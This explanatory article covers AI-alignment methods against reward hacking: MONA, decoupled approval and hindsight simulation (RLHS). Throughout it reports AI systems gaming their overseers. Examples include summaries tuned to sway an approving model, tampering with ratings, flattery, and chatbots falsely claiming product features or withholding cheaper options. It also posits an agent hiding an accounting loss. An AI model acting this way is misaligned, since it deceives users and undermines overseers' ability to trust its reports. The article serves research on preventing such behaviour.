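Cheating can return when overseers improve their forecasts by trying actions out. Farquhar and colleagues found this in the loan experiment when they gave each summary to a second model, which they didn't train, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The policy learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the profitable decision.

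Expert forecasters could cause the same problem without intending to. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders may notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without telling her why. She would then approve of the summary because of a trick she doesn't know about.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself, though this rules out plans she could judge but not carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish the task and score each action by the final reward, which would recreate ordinary training.

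### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A flattering reply and the booking assistant's false confirmation are each one action, so training will reinforce either if the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it can still gain by making the overseer expect good results from its current action.

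The designers also have to decide what counts as one step. If a step is a single line of code, the overseer may be able to judge it, but if it is a whole program, the agent could carry out an entire trick in one step. Shorter steps are safer but leave more of the planning to the overseer.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't tell in advance are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move.

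The agent can still do better than its overseer, though. Let V(s′) be the total reward she would expect to earn if she took over in situation s′, and suppose her approval of an action is the average of V(s′) over the situations it could lead to. MONA then chooses the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′)

Her own choice is one of the options, so the agent's choice has a Q at least as high as hers. Because this is true in every situation, a standard result in reinforcement learning implies that an agent that always chooses this way earns at least as much total reward as she would. The proof assumes exact forecasts and perfect training, and it applies only to the measured reward, which may be flawed.

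In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended it where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

### Rating an action the system didn't take

A system might also tamper with the feedback itself, for example by pressing a button that adds 10 points to every rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose drawing two actions independently from the policy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Suppose the policy presses the button half the time and works half the time, and the overseer's honest ratings are 0 for pressing and 1 for working. In standard training, pressing receives 10 and working receives 1, so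 the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time regardless of which action the overseer is rating. Both actions therefore gain 5 points on average, so pressing averages 5, working averages 6, and the agent learns to work.

The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. If an assistant persuaded its user to prefer flattery, flattering replies would gain more than others and the guarantee would fail. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition. In their simulated 3D environment, standard agents tampered with the feedback, while decoupled agents did their tasks well without tampering. Like MONA, the method also depends on the overseer being able to foresee which actions are good.

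### Ratings after the consequences

An AI system trained for approval can exploit an overseer's forecast of how things will turn out. A customer who has just heard that a television has everything she needs may rate the shop's chatbot highly, then change her mind when she unpacks the television. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters the consequences before asking for a rating. To avoid exposing real people to bad outcomes, they use a second model to simulate what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out.

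In their main setting, a customer chooses between three products and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have it. During training, Llama 3.1 70B plays a customer who talks to two shops' chatbots, decides what to buy and picks the shop it was more satisfied with. In ordinary training, it picks the shop right after the conversations, but in RLHS it is first told whether the product it bought has the feature.

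Liang and colleagues measure how well the customer did with a *true utility* score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate feedback got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

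The researchers then tested two Llama 3 8B chatbots on 200people, each of whom used one chatbot for one shopping task. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

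| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same first ratings, although one left people much worse off. A company that compared them on short-term ratings, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update, would have had no reason to choose the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers also found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how well the purchase turned out.

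This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the task suits hindsight unusually well. The outcome was a simple fact about a product, and participants learned it immediately. Someone who asks for career advice might not know for years whether it was good, and might never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. The purchases were also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake.

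People tested the finished chatbots, but Llama supplied the feedback for training. To check that Llama was a fair substitute, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with Llama's preference in all ten, which is encouraging, though ten is a very small number.

### What the customer still doesn't see

One of Liang and colleagues' own examples shows a problem with hindsight. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A, at $950, and Model B, at $770, both qualify. Model C costs $584, but its description doesn't mention the racks. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claims that C has adjustable racks. The one trained with hindsight recommends A and calls it the only suitable option. The customer buys A, finds that the racks adjust and never learns that she overpaid by $180.

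Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, which understates the problem, because the chatbot also made a false statement. The cause is again partial observability, since the simulated customer saw how the chosen product turned out but not the others. When the researchers showed the customer all the information, satisfaction aligned with true utility in the shopping simulations, but an overseer outside a simulation would rarely have such a complete record.

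The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps, the comparison between two policies is off by at most:

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, 50 simulated steps are enough to bring the error below 0.1. With γ at 0.99, which gives distant consequences more weight, it takes about 750. The proof assumes that these steps are accurate, but a simulation usually becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

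But a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to help. It mainly needs to be unaffected by what the chatbot tells the customer. A false promise of 8K resolution can change the customer's expectations without affecting what the simulation shows happening when she gets home. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated them.

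### Forecast or hindsight

The two approaches are almost opposites. MONA bases approval on people's forecasts of the results because an agent may have staged those results, while RLHS bases it on the results because a persuasive system may have distorted the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that forecasts will be safer for systems much more capable than people, with other methods used against single-step tricks such as sycophancy.

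Whether it is safer for people to judge an action before or after they see its results depends on what the system can influence. If a chatbot lies about a television, an overseer who rates the reply in advance may believe it, but one who rates it after seeing the delivery won't. But if an agent that runs a company's accounts delays recording a loss until the next quarter, a rater who sees only this quarter's results will reward the higher profit. An overseer who has to approve the delay in advance will ask why it helps the company, and may find no good reason.

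A better simulator could make hindsight riskier. If the simulator is too crude to include the accounting trick, the agent gains nothing in training by using it. With a more accurate simulator, the rater would see the higher profit and reward the trick, unless the simulator also showed the hidden loss. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that an agent trained inside a simulator has no incentive to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out.

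The two methods also have different drawbacks. MONA needs someone to judge every step, and it doesn't reward good but surprising plans. RLHS lets the rater reward a surprising plan that works, but someone has to build the simulation and decide which consequences to show.

Neither paper tests its method on long tasks with a large language model. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps each, and Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 2026 rerun of Camera Dropbox also uses a small grid, but larger systems would share the problem it addresses, since people can't rate every step by hand. A learned model of approval would need to predict which actions will be useful, and if it were trained to do that using rewards, it could learn to approve of the tricks that earned them.
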